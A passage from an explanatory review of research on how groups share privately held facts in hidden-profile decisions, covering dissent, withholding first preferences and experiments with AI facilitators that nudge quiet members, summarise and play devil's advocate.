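Greitemeyer and colleagues raise the possibility that one person, rather than the group, should collect the facts from everybody and make this kind of decision. The idea has some support, because people succeeded when they read Faulmüller and colleagues' lists in full before forming a preference. But a committee often exists partly so that no single person decides, and its members may be less willing to carry out a decision they didn't make.

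### Starting with real disagreement

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied authentic dissent, or disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. According to a summary of this research from the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced in *minority influence theory* (2010), dissenters are valuable even when they are wrong, because they make others feel free to say what they believe and prompt people to search for information and consider more options. However, much of the evidence concerns how individuals respond to a dissenting opinion, and reading one on paper is different from arguing with a colleague.

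In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested how real disagreement affects groups of three choosing among four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each member saw only three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others.

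The researchers first asked people which candidate they preferred, then used their answers to form groups that agreed or disagreed, with or without a supporter of the best candidate. This design required four candidates. With three, a group in which everyone disagrees always includes someone who prefers the best candidate, so it's impossible to tell whether the disagreement or the supporter helped. An experiment that Brodbeck and others published in 2002 had this problem.

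| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same weaker candidate | 7% of 28 |
| Disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 26% of 46 |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred the best candidate | 62% of 42 |
| Every member had all the facts | 100% of 19 |

Disagreement helped even when no member initially preferred the best candidate. These groups chose the best candidate 26% of the time, compared with 7% for groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate. The difference is narrowly statistically significant, and 26% is about what groups would achieve by picking one of the four candidates at random. It made little difference whether two members agreed against a third or all three preferred different candidates. Disagreement in these groups seems to have done more to keep them from choosing the shared wrong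 candidate than to help them find the best one.

Having a member who already supported the best candidate made a much larger difference. Groups with one such supporter chose the best candidate 62% of the time, compared with the third expected if groups chose each candidate in proportion to the number of members who preferred that candidate. The supporters had no more information than anyone else and couldn't prove their case at the start. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that the groups built the proof together as members shared what they knew. Because there were few supporters, the researchers could not assign people to these groups entirely at random, and people who preferred the best candidate despite misleading information may have differed from the rest in other ways.

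The videotapes help explain the results. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. The groups that disagreed also mentioned 71% of the available facts rather than 54%, repeated each one more than twice as often, and learned nearly twice as many private facts from one another. One of the groups that agreed mentioned no facts and chose the candidate everyone already liked.

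How much a group talked about the best candidate mattered most. Groups that agreed mentioned 46% of the facts about that candidate, groups that disagreed but had no one supporting the candidate mentioned 58%, and groups with a supporter mentioned 77%. Once the researchers accounted for this, disagreement itself had little further effect on the decision. Talking longer is probably not enough, because other hidden-profile experiments have lengthened discussion without improving decisions. Groups that disagreed also spent less of their time repeating shared facts and facts that supported the speaker's own preference.

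Disagreement didn't help in Stasser and Titus's experiment, possibly because the groups had too little of it. Members didn't always draw the expected conclusions from the facts they were given, and by a later calculation at most 27% of the groups had the planned mix of preferences.

Real disagreement looks far more effective than assigned advocacy, but the Munich and airline experiments aren't directly comparable. The wrong options were less tempting in the airline task, and the airline groups had no fixed time limit, while the Munich groups had 13 minutes. There is still reason to expect a difference, because a member who really prefers a candidate can keep making the case until the others answer it, whereas the advocates in Munich changed sides every three minutes.

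A chair forming a committee for a single appointment could look for people who disagree, but a company board can't change its membership for each decision. Disagreement also takes time and can damage relationships. It is useless if the dissenters keep quiet, so the group has to make criticism acceptable. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir in which groups with a norm of critical discussion made better decisions in hidden-profile tasks.

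### Keeping first preferences back

Disagreement among members helps, but announcing preferences at the start seems to do harm. In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) gave people working alone the facts that other members of a supposed group held. Some participants also received invented reports of which candidates those members preferred. They were less likely to find the best candidate than participants who were told no preferences.

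*Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) describes a memory test suggesting that people who knew the others' preferences had paid less attention to the facts, which appears to be why knowing them did harm. Two of the experiments ruled out the possibility that participants were defending their own position or had too much to read. Knowing the preferences did harm even when one of the other members supported the right candidate.

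Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt then repeated the test with 180 students in 60 face-to-face groups. Again, groups that began by exchanging preferences made worse decisions. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions start this way, so chairs should have many chances to try opening a meeting without exchanging preferences.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the failure of earlier rules that put facts before preferences. Researchers in the earlier experiments measured whether groups still favoured shared facts, while Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt measured whether groups chose correctly. A group might discuss the same facts in both cases but listen more carefully when it doesn't yet know who supports whom. Withholding preferences doesn't guarantee a correct choice, though. The advocates in Munich also kept theirs to themselves during the structured part of the discussion, and most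 of their groups still chose wrongly.

A group can get the benefits of both disagreement and withholding preferences if it times them right. A chair could ask each member to write down a preference privately, have the group go through the facts, and only then discuss the disagreements. Members would stay interested in the facts because the result would not yet look settled, and dissenters could still argue their case. This combination is plausible, but the experiments tested disagreement and withholding preferences separately.

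The stepladder technique controls when people enter the discussion. Rogelberg and O'Connor (1998), in *Extending the stepladder technique*, describe an experiment with groups of four. Two members talked for seven minutes, a third joined them for another seven, and then the last member joined. The groups ranked 12 items from a plane crash by their importance for survival in winter. Their rankings were better than those of groups that met together from the start, and better than those of their own most expert members. But the task wasn't a hidden profile, so the result doesn't show that the technique would bring out a fact only one person knows.

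### Trained facilitators

There is much less evidence about trained facilitators than about procedures. In Greitemeyer and colleagues' experiment, the experimenters set the rules, and in Dennis's, the groups used software. Larson and colleagues trained group members in one experiment and studied leaders inside the group in two others. None of these studies tested a professional from outside the group who watches the discussion and decides when to step in. Alsobay and colleagues added a human facilitator to some groups, without a significant effect on the decision, but the facilitators were ordinary online participants with brief instructions.

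A skilled facilitator might do better than any single procedure by combining several and choosing when to use each. An experienced facilitator might also notice when someone is holding back, which a fixed rule can't do. These expectations are reasonable, but they rest on experiments with the separate techniques, not on tests of facilitators who combine them.

Professional facilitators are also expensive. Alsobay and colleagues looked up 316 meeting facilitators in the United States in February 2025 and found that the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. Many committees would not pay that for a single appointment, so the alternative to an AI facilitator is often an untrained chair or no facilitator.

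## Getting the fact said: AI that prompts quiet members

Alsobay and colleagues compared groups that had an AI facilitator, an untrained human facilitator or no facilitator. Their experiment, which appeared in October 2026, involved 1,475 online participants in the United States and 281 groups. Each group of five had ten minutes in a text chat to decide which of three fictional cities should host a large sporting event.

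The researchers assigned the groups at random to four conditions:

- **No help:** 70 groups simply talked.
- **A reminder:** 71 groups saw one message at the start, which told them that people might have different information and should share all of it.
- **A human facilitator:** 70 groups had a sixth participant with a short set of instructions.
- **An AI facilitator:** 70 groups had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It read the conversation so far and posted a message every 90 seconds, and it also replied whenever a member addressed it.

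The human and AI facilitators both had to make sure everyone spoke and shared what they knew, and to keep track of the pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities, so they could only guide how the group discussed them.

### Why every member first prefers the wrong city

There were ten facts about each city. Eldoron is clearly the best choice when all the facts are counted, with good ones adding a point and bad ones subtracting one. But each member's own facts favored Myloria.

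| Whose facts | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 facts | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Pink | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Red | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Orange | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Blue | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Green | 1 | 3 | 2 |

*Pink, Red, Orange, Blue and Green are the members' names in the chat.*

Five of Eldoron's seven good points were private, including its easy public transport and its standing as a tourist destination. Two of Myloria's three bad points, its traffic and its confusing layout, were also private. If a group mentions every fact that at least two members know but none of the private ones, Myloria leads Eldoron by four points to one. Each of those seven private facts closes the gap by one point, so the group needs to hear four of them before Eldoron moves ahead.

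Red, Orange and Blue held all 15 private facts in the task. Pink and Green knew only facts that someone else also knew. A facilitator who drew Pink into the conversation would make it more balanced, but could not get a private fact from Pink.

### What the AI got people to say

Groups with the AI mentioned an average of 2.9 more facts than groups with no help, 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, and 1.6 more than groups that saw the reminder. Neither the reminder nor the human facilitator clearly improved on no help. The researchers separately used GPT-4o to identify the facts in the transcripts. Its labels exactly matched theirs in 95% of 272 test messages, so miscounting is unlikely to explain the difference.

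The increase seems to have come mainly from the quietest members. The person who contributed least added about 0.4 more new facts in groups with the AI than in groups with no help, while the person who contributed most added no more. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of those with no help, 44% with the reminder and 47% with a human facilitator. The groups with the AI shared more facts without writing more messages overall. They also spread their attention somewhat more evenly across the three cities.

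The AI singled people out much more often than the human facilitators did. On average, 68% of its messages in a discussion addressed a particular member, for instance by telling Red that the group hadn't heard from them. Only 25% of the human facilitators' messages did so, and nearly a quarter of them never addressed anyone individually.

Alsobay and colleagues suggest that these requests worked through social pressure, since the whole group could see whether the person answered. The experiment can't confirm this because the AI also kept a tally of pros and cons, and members may have spoken up to fill gaps in it. The AI's messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators, so the AI and human facilitators differed in much more than whom they addressed.

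### More facts, but no better decisions

The researchers counted a group as choosing a city if a majority of its members picked it. They also worked out which city each group would have chosen if it had added up the facts it mentioned.

| Help the group had | Chose the best city | Would have chosen it by adding up the facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 60% |
| Reminder | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 30% | 47% |
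| AI facilitator | 23% | 63% |

The differences within each column are small enough to be due to chance. With about 70 groups per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But based on a rough confidence interval from these figures, the AI probably did not raise the success rate by more than about six percentage points over no help.

The last column suggests that many of the extra facts were not the ones that mattered. The AI groups mentioned almost three more facts than the unaided groups, but the facts favoured Eldoron in 63% of AI groups, close to the 60% of unaided groups. The count included neutral facts and facts that several members already knew, so it could rise without making Eldoron look any better.

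But at least 40% of the AI groups had heard enough to choose Eldoron and still chose another city, as nearly all the groups using Dennis's meeting software did. Alsobay and colleagues scored each city using only the facts a group had mentioned, then tested how well the scores predicted the group's choice. Each extra point for Eldoron multiplied the odds of choosing it over Myloria by about 1.5, while each extra point for Myloria cut those odds by about half. In the statistical model, a point for Myloria had 86% more weight than a point for Eldoron. The weights would have been equal if groups had treated the cities evenly.

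This fits the earlier evidence that people judge new facts in light of their existing preferences. But it is only a correlation, and groups may have mentioned more of Myloria's good points because they had already settled on it. If the difference does reflect how members weighed the facts, a facilitator might help more by asking about problems with the favourite than by asking for good points about the alternatives. On these estimates, mentioning Myloria's traffic would have moved a group almost twice as far as mentioning Eldoron's public transport.

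### Prompting in public or in private

Members rated the AI better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting. They disagreed about being named in front of the group. One wrote that the AI "reminded me to start sharing more". Another felt pressured, "like it singled me out".

A message asking a quiet member to contribute is often called a nudge, and it doesn't have to be public. Do, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, tested several ways of delivering one. They gave 42 online groups of three to six people 30 minutes to write an advertising slogan for a bake sale. Every six minutes, a chatbot with prewritten messages picked out the member who had written the fewest messages or used the fewest different words. It then did one of the following, depending on the group:

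- It named the member in the public chat and asked for their opinions.
- It sent the same request privately.
- It addressed everyone, publicly or privately, saying that some people had written less than others.
- It privately asked the most active member to bring the quiet one in.
- It made a general statement about the value of balanced participation, which served as the comparison.

The researchers measured how unevenly members contributed, adjusting for the quality of their messages. On this measure, 0 means everyone contributed equally, and values near 1 mean one person contributed almost everything. Members also rated how intrusive the chatbot was and how embarrassing its messages were, on scales from 1 to 7.

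| How the prompt reached the member | Unevenness | Intrusiveness | Embarrassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, naming the member | 0.19 | 3.75 | 3.91 |
| Private, naming the member | 0.11 | 2.89 | 3.38 |
| Public, addressed to everyone | 0.10 | 4.06 | 3.58 |
| Private, addressed to everyone | 0.13 | 3.76 | 3.23 |
| Through another member | no clear difference from public naming | 2.86 | 2.93 |
| General statement | 0.15 | 4.34 | 4.12 |

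Do and colleagues had expected public naming to work well because it creates pressure, but participation was significantly more equal when the chatbot named the person privately or addressed everyone publicly. Members' comments suggest why. Twenty people in the public-naming groups mentioned embarrassment or withdrawal as a drawback, and ten said the named person might feel singled out or even attacked. Some quiet members apparently answered the prompt and then went quiet again.

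Twelve people said private prompts were easy to ignore, and nine said the recipient could still feel singled out. Nobody else knew about the request, so the rest of the group couldn't help by inviting that person to speak.

Having the chatbot ask an active member to draw out a quiet one felt less intrusive and less embarrassing than having it name the quiet member publicly. The active members often reworded the chatbot's stock request more naturally, for example by asking a colleague which slogan she liked best so far. But some ignored the chatbot because they were busy with the task, and others found it awkward to be given the role.

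There were only seven groups in each condition, so these comparisons are not very reliable. The embarrassment ratings are also hard to interpret, because the general statement was rated the most embarrassing even though it named nobody. People may partly have been rating how annoying they found the chatbot. None of the methods detectably affected the quality of the slogans.

No one in these groups had private facts, either. A member who has nothing to say about a slogan may find a public request painful, but one with a list of facts on the screen can answer by reading one out. This may be why public requests brought out more facts in the three-city experiment. Alsobay and colleagues suggest private requests as a way to reduce distraction but didn't test them, so it remains unclear whether public or private requests would bring out more private information.

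Larger-scale evidence suggests that private nudges get people to speak. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform for video discussions of public policy that runs without a human moderator. If someone hasn't spoken for a set time, usually three minutes, the platform shows only them a message. It may ask for their thoughts in general or on an argument the group has barely discussed. The platform randomly skips some nudges, so researchers can compare people who received one with people who otherwise would have.

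Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) studied private nudges to speak in 1,368 discussions in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*. A nudge made people 65% more likely to ask to speak within the next 30 seconds. That is a relative increase, so if 10% would have asked anyway, 16.5% would after a nudge. An LLM rated the resulting contributions about as highly as others. Participants were giving opinions on material that everyone could read, so the result shows that private nudges can get people to speak, but not that they bring out facts only one member holds.

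A private message would let the third member of the hiring committee think about whether to mention the rescued project, and decide against it without her colleagues watching her refuse.

### When someone else is taking up the time

Some members are quiet because others leave them no room to speak, so nudging the quiet members would target the wrong people. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to change the whole group's behaviour by intervening between meetings. Their chatbot, Emily, privately asked each person for feedback after a meeting and anonymously passed on what they approved. Before the next meeting, it asked each recipient to set a goal based on the feedback and to recall a time they had fallen short of it.

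In a laboratory study with 28 people who already knew one another, speaking times became more balanced. In a trial with ten people at a small consulting firm, participants found it hard to judge feedback when they didn't know who had given it, and they were reluctant to disturb the firm's hierarchy. They mostly used the chatbot to reflect on their own behaviour rather than to send feedback to colleagues.

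### Prompts that backfire

Telling people how much they are contributing can make a team work less hard. Gupta, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Using Digital Nudges to Enhance Collective Intelligence in Online Collaboration*, tested four automatic nudges, using the word more broadly for any prompt meant to improve how a team works. More than 500 people took part, in nearly 170 online groups of three or four. The Tepper School of Business, where one of the researchers works, summarises the results:

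| What the nudge did | Effect |
|---|---|
| Asked members to discuss their skills and how to use them | Improved the group's ability to work together |
| Asked members to discuss whether and how to divide the work | None |
| Had members discuss assignments and tick off completed work | Weakened the group's strategy |
| Showed each member's share of the effort as they worked | Reduced the group's total effort |

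Two later experiments, reported in Carnegie Mellon University's *Real-Time Feedback on Metrics of Collaborative Processes Failed to Boost Performance*, give a possible reason for the last result. Teams of four did an online search-and-rescue task. Live feedback on effort, use of skills and coordination changed how teams behaved but did not improve their performance. When the researchers showed only the effort measure, performance fell because teams focused on it and paid less attention to coordination.

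These groups weren't solving hidden profiles, but an AI facilitator could easily make the same mistake. Do and colleagues' chatbot told people they had written fewer messages than others. A member can raise their count by agreeing with the last speaker or repeating a fact everyone knows. The one nudge that helped in Gupta and colleagues' experiment got members to talk about what each could offer, which is closer to asking who knows what.

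An AI facilitator can look for members who have not shared specific information, as well as members who have said little. Córdova and colleagues tested a GPT-5 facilitator with instructions to favour a nudge when a member had spoken only in general terms, without mentioning a specific attribute of any candidate. It also had to hold back early in the discussion and after a recent nudge.

An AI facilitator that speaks less may also make people more comfortable. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had an LLM develop its own rules for facilitation from earlier conversations, then used those rules with 154 groups of three. This facilitator spoke about 25% less often than earlier versions with instructions written by the researchers. Members reported less friction and said they felt more comfortable speaking, and the groups were just as productive. However, the two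 sets of groups took part in separate studies, and the facilitators also differed in what they said.

### Finding out who holds the fact

In the three-city experiment, an AI that knew who held the private facts could have questioned Red, Orange and Blue and left Pink and Green alone. Real facilitators have to work out who knows what. Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme (2025) created a test of this ability, called PeopleJoin, in *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering*.

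Each task takes place in an invented organisation of 2 to 20 people. One employee asks an AI agent a question, and colleagues' documents usually contain part of the answer. The agent can search a directory of what people probably know, message them one at a time and ask follow-up questions. The directory is vague and sometimes names someone who doesn't have the information but knows who does. Other LLMs play the colleagues. The agent's final answer scores 100 if complete, 50 if partly right and 0 if wrong.

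The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 54.8 over 500 questions. The researchers compared it with simpler approaches using the same model:

| What the agent did | Average score | Messages per question |
|---|---|---|
| Chose whom to ask and followed up | 54.8 | 9.0 |
| Sent everyone the original question once | 34.6 | 11.4 |
| Asked no colleagues | 19.2 | 4.1 |

Asking everyone the same thing took more messages and produced worse answers than choosing whom to ask. This is the closest equivalent here to reminding a whole committee to share what it knows, which did little in the three-city experiment. The more selective agent reached 89% of the people it needed on average, but about four in ten of those it contacted weren't needed. Its score fell to 38 on questions where the directory pointed to the wrong person and the agent had to follow a referral.

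Jhamtani and colleagues examined 40 of the imperfect answers. In 30% of them, the agent missed someone relevant and gave a wrong answer. In another 25%, it asked a question so badly worded or so narrow that colleagues concluded they had nothing useful. A facilitator could make the second mistake with the hiring committee by asking whether anyone has managed the first candidate. The third member, who worked alongside the candidate, could truthfully say no.

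Most of these results depend on simulated colleagues, who have no reason to keep quiet. When a person played one of the colleagues in 100 of the tasks, the agent averaged 50, slightly better than the 44 it averaged in a full simulation. But those participants had the relevant document and were told to behave like respectful colleagues.

The models in PeopleJoin are now old, but newer ones still have trouble getting the right facts from people. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested four leading LLMs on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, in which a human operator knew facts missing from the records. Without those facts, the models' first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 28% when all the facts were supplied at the start.

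The operators didn't always correct a mistake when they saw one. In 79 sessions with 19 people, 43% of replies to an incorrect plan left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from a simulated operator. An AI facilitator that does well with simulated members may therefore do much worse in a real meeting.

The committee member might likewise hear a summary that favours the second candidate, find nothing wrong with it and not think of a project from years ago. She would be more likely to remember it if the facilitator asked whether anyone had seen either candidate deal with a failing project. The facilitator would need to know what the new post involves to ask that.

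## Getting the fact used: summaries, challenges and better timing

A well-chosen question may get the committee member to mention the rescued project, but her colleagues still have to take it into account. Córdova and colleagues built an AI facilitator for both steps and tested it on their professor-hiring task with 138 groups of three. A third of the unaided groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 57% of the groups with the AI.

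Forty-six groups had no AI. In another 46, each member had a private AI facilitator whose messages nobody else could see. In the remaining 46, one AI facilitator posted to the whole group.

### How the facilitator decided when to speak

Each candidate had ten ratings of "average", "good" or "exceptional", and the instructions said that the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings was the right choice. Each member's four public and two private ratings pointed to a different favourite.

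| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First member | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second member | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third member | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Someone who has all ten ratings | 4 | 3 | 3 |

To find the best candidate, members have to say which ratings their totals include. Adding up the totals alone gives A six, B five and C seven, because it counts C's two public ratings three times.

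The facilitator used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and worked in four steps:

1. Every ten seconds, the system checked the chat for new messages from members.
2. If it found one, GPT-5 scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 according to how helpful each would be at that moment. The options were a summary, a nudge to a quiet member and a devil's advocate message.
3. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that message, in fewer than 75 words.
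4. If a member had posted something in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again with the updated conversation.

GPT-5 had instructions to score a summary higher when members were discussing several things at once or asking what they had covered. The devil's advocate scored higher when everyone agreed quickly and nobody objected. All three options scored lower at the start of a discussion or soon after a similar message. The instructions defined a moderate need as 60 to 70, so the facilitator was supposed to stay silent unless the need was greater.

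The facilitator had none of the ratings until members mentioned them. Its summaries then listed and counted each candidate's exceptional ratings. Since the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, the summary was almost a running score. A facilitator could also list each candidate's strengths for a real hiring committee, but the committee would have no such simple rule for comparing candidates.

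The devil's advocate message named the candidate the group favoured, picked a rival and gave reasons to prefer the rival. This message adds an argument, so it is a content intervention, although Córdova and colleagues describe their facilitator as supporting the group's process.

Nearly everyone received a summary. The devil's advocate reached 56% of people with a private AI and 76% of those in groups with a shared one. Nudges reached 22% and 59%, respectively. The figure for the shared AI was higher partly because the whole group saw any nudge it sent to one member.

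### What changed in the discussions

Both versions of the AI led to the same number of correct decisions.

| | No AI | Private AI | Group AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that agreed on the best candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Private facts mentioned about the best candidate, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Combining the two AI conditions gives a rough confidence interval of 7 to 41 percentage points for the improvement. The AI very probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

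Only the group AI clearly increased the number of private facts mentioned about the best candidate. It also reduced by about a third the number of vague statements, such as saying that a candidate had many exceptional ratings without naming them. This reduction could matter in this task because vague totals lead the group to count shared ratings more than once. Groups with the private AI repeated public facts about half as often as unaided groups. This comparison adjusts for how much the groups talked and how many different facts they covered.

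With either a group AI or a private one, members wrote nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a choice. Members preferred the group AI, and some who had a private AI disliked not knowing what it was telling their colleagues.

### How much of the gain came from hearing more facts

Most of the improvement seems to have come after members had shared the facts. Córdova and colleagues calculated how many members of each group could have seen that A was best from their own ratings and those mentioned in the group. Every group began with one such member, because the first member's ratings already favoured A. The number could fall to zero if the other members mentioned B's or C's private strengths but not A's. All three members could see that A was best only if the group mentioned all three of A's private exceptional ratings.

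| Members who could see that A was best | No AI | Private AI | Group AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| 1 | 5 of 20 | 12 of 27 | 7 of 18 |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | 9 of 15 | 10 of 12 | 13 of 19 |

*Each cell gives the number of groups that agreed on A, out of all the groups in that position.*

Córdova and colleagues don't use these figures to divide up the gain, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that the group AI changed only what members said, and that groups then succeeded as often as unaided groups in the same position. The expected number of correct decisions would be

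5 × 1/8 + 18 × 5/20 + 4 × 0/3 + 19 × 9/15 ≈ 16.5

That is 36% of the 46 groups, but 57% actually succeeded. On this estimate, hearing more facts accounts for about three of the 24 percentage points gained. The same calculation for the private AI gives 32%, slightly below the unaided rate, so hearing more facts explains none of its gain. All of A's private strengths were heard in 12 groups with the private AI, compared with 15 groups without any AI.

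The reverse calculation keeps the unaided groups' disclosure but gives them the AI groups' success rates. They would succeed 55% of the time with the group AI's rates and 62% with the private AI's. This again suggests that disclosure made little difference.

These estimates are approximate. Some cells contain so few groups that one different decision would noticeably change their success rates. The AI also influenced which groups ended up in each row, so groups in the same row may differ in other ways. The count includes only ratings that members named, although a vague remark about a candidate's strengths could also have persuaded someone.

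Córdova and colleagues suggest that the private AI may have changed how people judged what they heard. A claim that a member doubted when a colleague made it might have seemed better supported when the member read it again in a summary. That would help with the problem of social validation, although the AI would only be repeating the claim without confirming it. In the hiring committee, a summary that included the rescued project would remind members of it without giving them a new reason to believe it.

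### Better decisions or more agreement

A group counted as successful only if all three members voted for the best candidate. The AI could therefore have raised the success rate by getting members to agree, even if it did little to help them judge the candidates.

Córdova and colleagues report how much the AI raised the odds of a unanimous vote. Their odds ratios and confidence intervals match 23 unanimous groups without an AI, 37 with the private AI and 38 with the group AI. Subtracting the groups that agreed on the best candidate from each count gives the number that agreed on a wrong one.

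| | No AI | Private AI | Group AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Agreed on another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Did not agree | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Unanimous groups were right about as often with the AI as without it. The main change was that far fewer groups remained split. More groups also agreed on a wrong candidate, although that increase was small enough to be due to chance.

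The previous calculation has the same problem, because its success rates also depend on unanimity. Some of the improvement that seems to come from better use of the facts may come from groups with an AI being better at ending disagreements. For example, when no member could have seen from the named ratings that A was best, six of 11 groups with an AI still agreed on A, compared with one of eight without. Better reasoning about those ratings can't explain these successes, though the number of groups is tiny.

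The AI did more than make groups agree, because most of the added agreement was on the best candidate. Compared with the unaided groups, 14 more groups were unanimous with the private AI and 15 more with the group AI. In each case, the number agreeing on the best candidate rose by 11. If the extra groups had picked a candidate at random, only about five would have been right.

Many of the split groups may already have had two votes for the best candidate, so the AI may only have had to win over the third member. If every split group had a two-to-one majority, and these majorities were right as often as the unanimous groups, counting majority decisions would give success rates of 65% without an AI, 70% with the private AI and 68% with the group AI. Almost all of the benefit would disappear. This is only an illustration, since some groups may have split three ways. Ending a split is useful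 in itself for a committee that needs a unanimous decision, but a committee that decides by majority might gain much less from the AI.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), AI facilitation did not significantly increase consensus in groups of three deciding how to divide money between charities.

### Why the two main experiments disagree

In the three-city experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, GPT-4o got more facts into the discussion but didn't improve decisions. The two experiments differed in many ways besides the AI model.

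| | Three cities | New professor |
|---|---|---|
| Group size and time | Five people, ten minutes | Three people, at least five minutes |
| Preferences suggested by members' own facts | All for the same wrong city | Each for a different candidate, including the best |
| Rule for comparing the options | Members had to judge the facts | Most exceptional ratings wins |
| Payment | Fixed | $1.50 bonus each if all chose correctly |
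| Measure of success | Majority chose the best city | All chose the best candidate |
| AI model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When the AI spoke | Every 90 seconds and when addressed | When it judged the need strong enough |
| What the AI knew about who held what | Nothing | The topics each member had ratings on, or only its own member's topics if private |
| Challenge to the favourite | Not part of its instructions | One of its three options |

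The starting preferences probably matter most. In the professor task, one person's ratings already favoured the best candidate, and the other two people disagreed with each other at first. In the face-to-face experiment on hiring a pilot, groups with that mix of views did far better than groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator could help an existing supporter argue for the best candidate, while GPT-4o had to help groups find reasons to choose a city that nobody favoured at first.

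The scoring rule also made the professor task easier, because anyone could check the answer by counting once the right ratings were in the summary. Groups discussing the cities, by contrast, had to decide whether easy public transport mattered more than friendly residents, and their members could reasonably disagree.

Another important difference is how the experiments measured success. In the three-city experiment, 254 of the 281 groups reported a unanimous decision, so an AI that mainly ended disagreements could have changed very little. In the professor experiment, half of the unaided groups remained split, leaving much more room for improvement.

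The effect of the AI's knowledge of who held what is harder to assess. The group AI's instructions listed the topics that each member had private ratings on, such as mentorship and teaching, but prohibited it from mentioning which information was private. It could ask the right person about the right topic, as a committee can when it knows its members' areas of expertise. This may help explain why more private facts came out. But groups with the private AI, which knew only its own member's topics, made just as many correct decisions, so the overall gain did not require a complete list.

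GPT-5 is also more capable than GPT-4o, and adaptive timing may have made its messages more useful. Neither experiment varied these features separately. A more informative test would give Córdova and colleagues' facilitator to groups whose members all initially favour the same wrong option, and count both majority and unanimous decisions. Córdova and colleagues suggest aligning members' initial preferences to make the task harder.

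### Challenging the group's favourite

The professor experiment doesn't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because every AI group could also receive summaries and nudges. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this role on its own, with 350 people in 120 groups (*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, 2024).

The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members read a defendant's profile, made their own predictions and saw the prediction of a separate AI system called RiskComp. They then discussed the case, made final predictions and took the majority view as the group's answer. Everyone read the same information about the defendant, so this was not a hidden-profile task.

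Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four versions, all based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Each version challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the view that most members held at the start, and either asked three critical questions at the beginning or replied throughout the discussion. To decide whether to object, the two versions that replied throughout checked whether a member was analysing the case, and then whether that member agreed with the view they had to challenge. They objected only if both were true.

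Groups made more accurate predictions when the devil's advocate challenged RiskComp throughout the discussion. The estimated gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about seven percentage points for a right-or-wrong prediction. The result was barely statistically significant, and Chiang and colleagues compared four versions on several measures, so it could easily be due to chance.

Neither version that challenged the majority had a significant effect. This result is more relevant to hidden profiles, because the view that needs challenging is usually the group's own. Only 17 groups had the version that challenged the majority throughout, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a useful benefit. But the result fits earlier evidence that people playing devil's advocate are less persuasive than those who really disagree.

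Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's arguments were not convincing enough, or that challenging the majority made people less confident and less willing to talk. The devil's advocate sometimes repeated itself or asked about information that wasn't in the profile.

Groups with the version that improved accuracy talked for longer, but their members rated their own performance lower than members with any other version did. They also found their colleagues' information less useful than people without a devil's advocate did. A company that relied on members' ratings could therefore drop the version that worked best.

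Córdova and colleagues' version had some advantages. It used a newer model, waited for signs of quick agreement and could draw on facts from the discussion. But it could not detect whether the favourite was wrong, so if a group had correctly settled on A, it would have argued for B or C. In the hiring committee, a general argument for the first candidate would probably achieve less than asking what the rescued project shows about each candidate's fitness for the post.

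### Asking for facts without organising them

A facilitator can do harm if it brings out facts but leaves the group to make sense of them. In a master's thesis from Taiwan, *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, Hsu (2026) tested this with a hidden-profile task on the messaging app LINE. Each group had three people and an AI that either asked for information, integrated what members had said, did both, or did not intervene.

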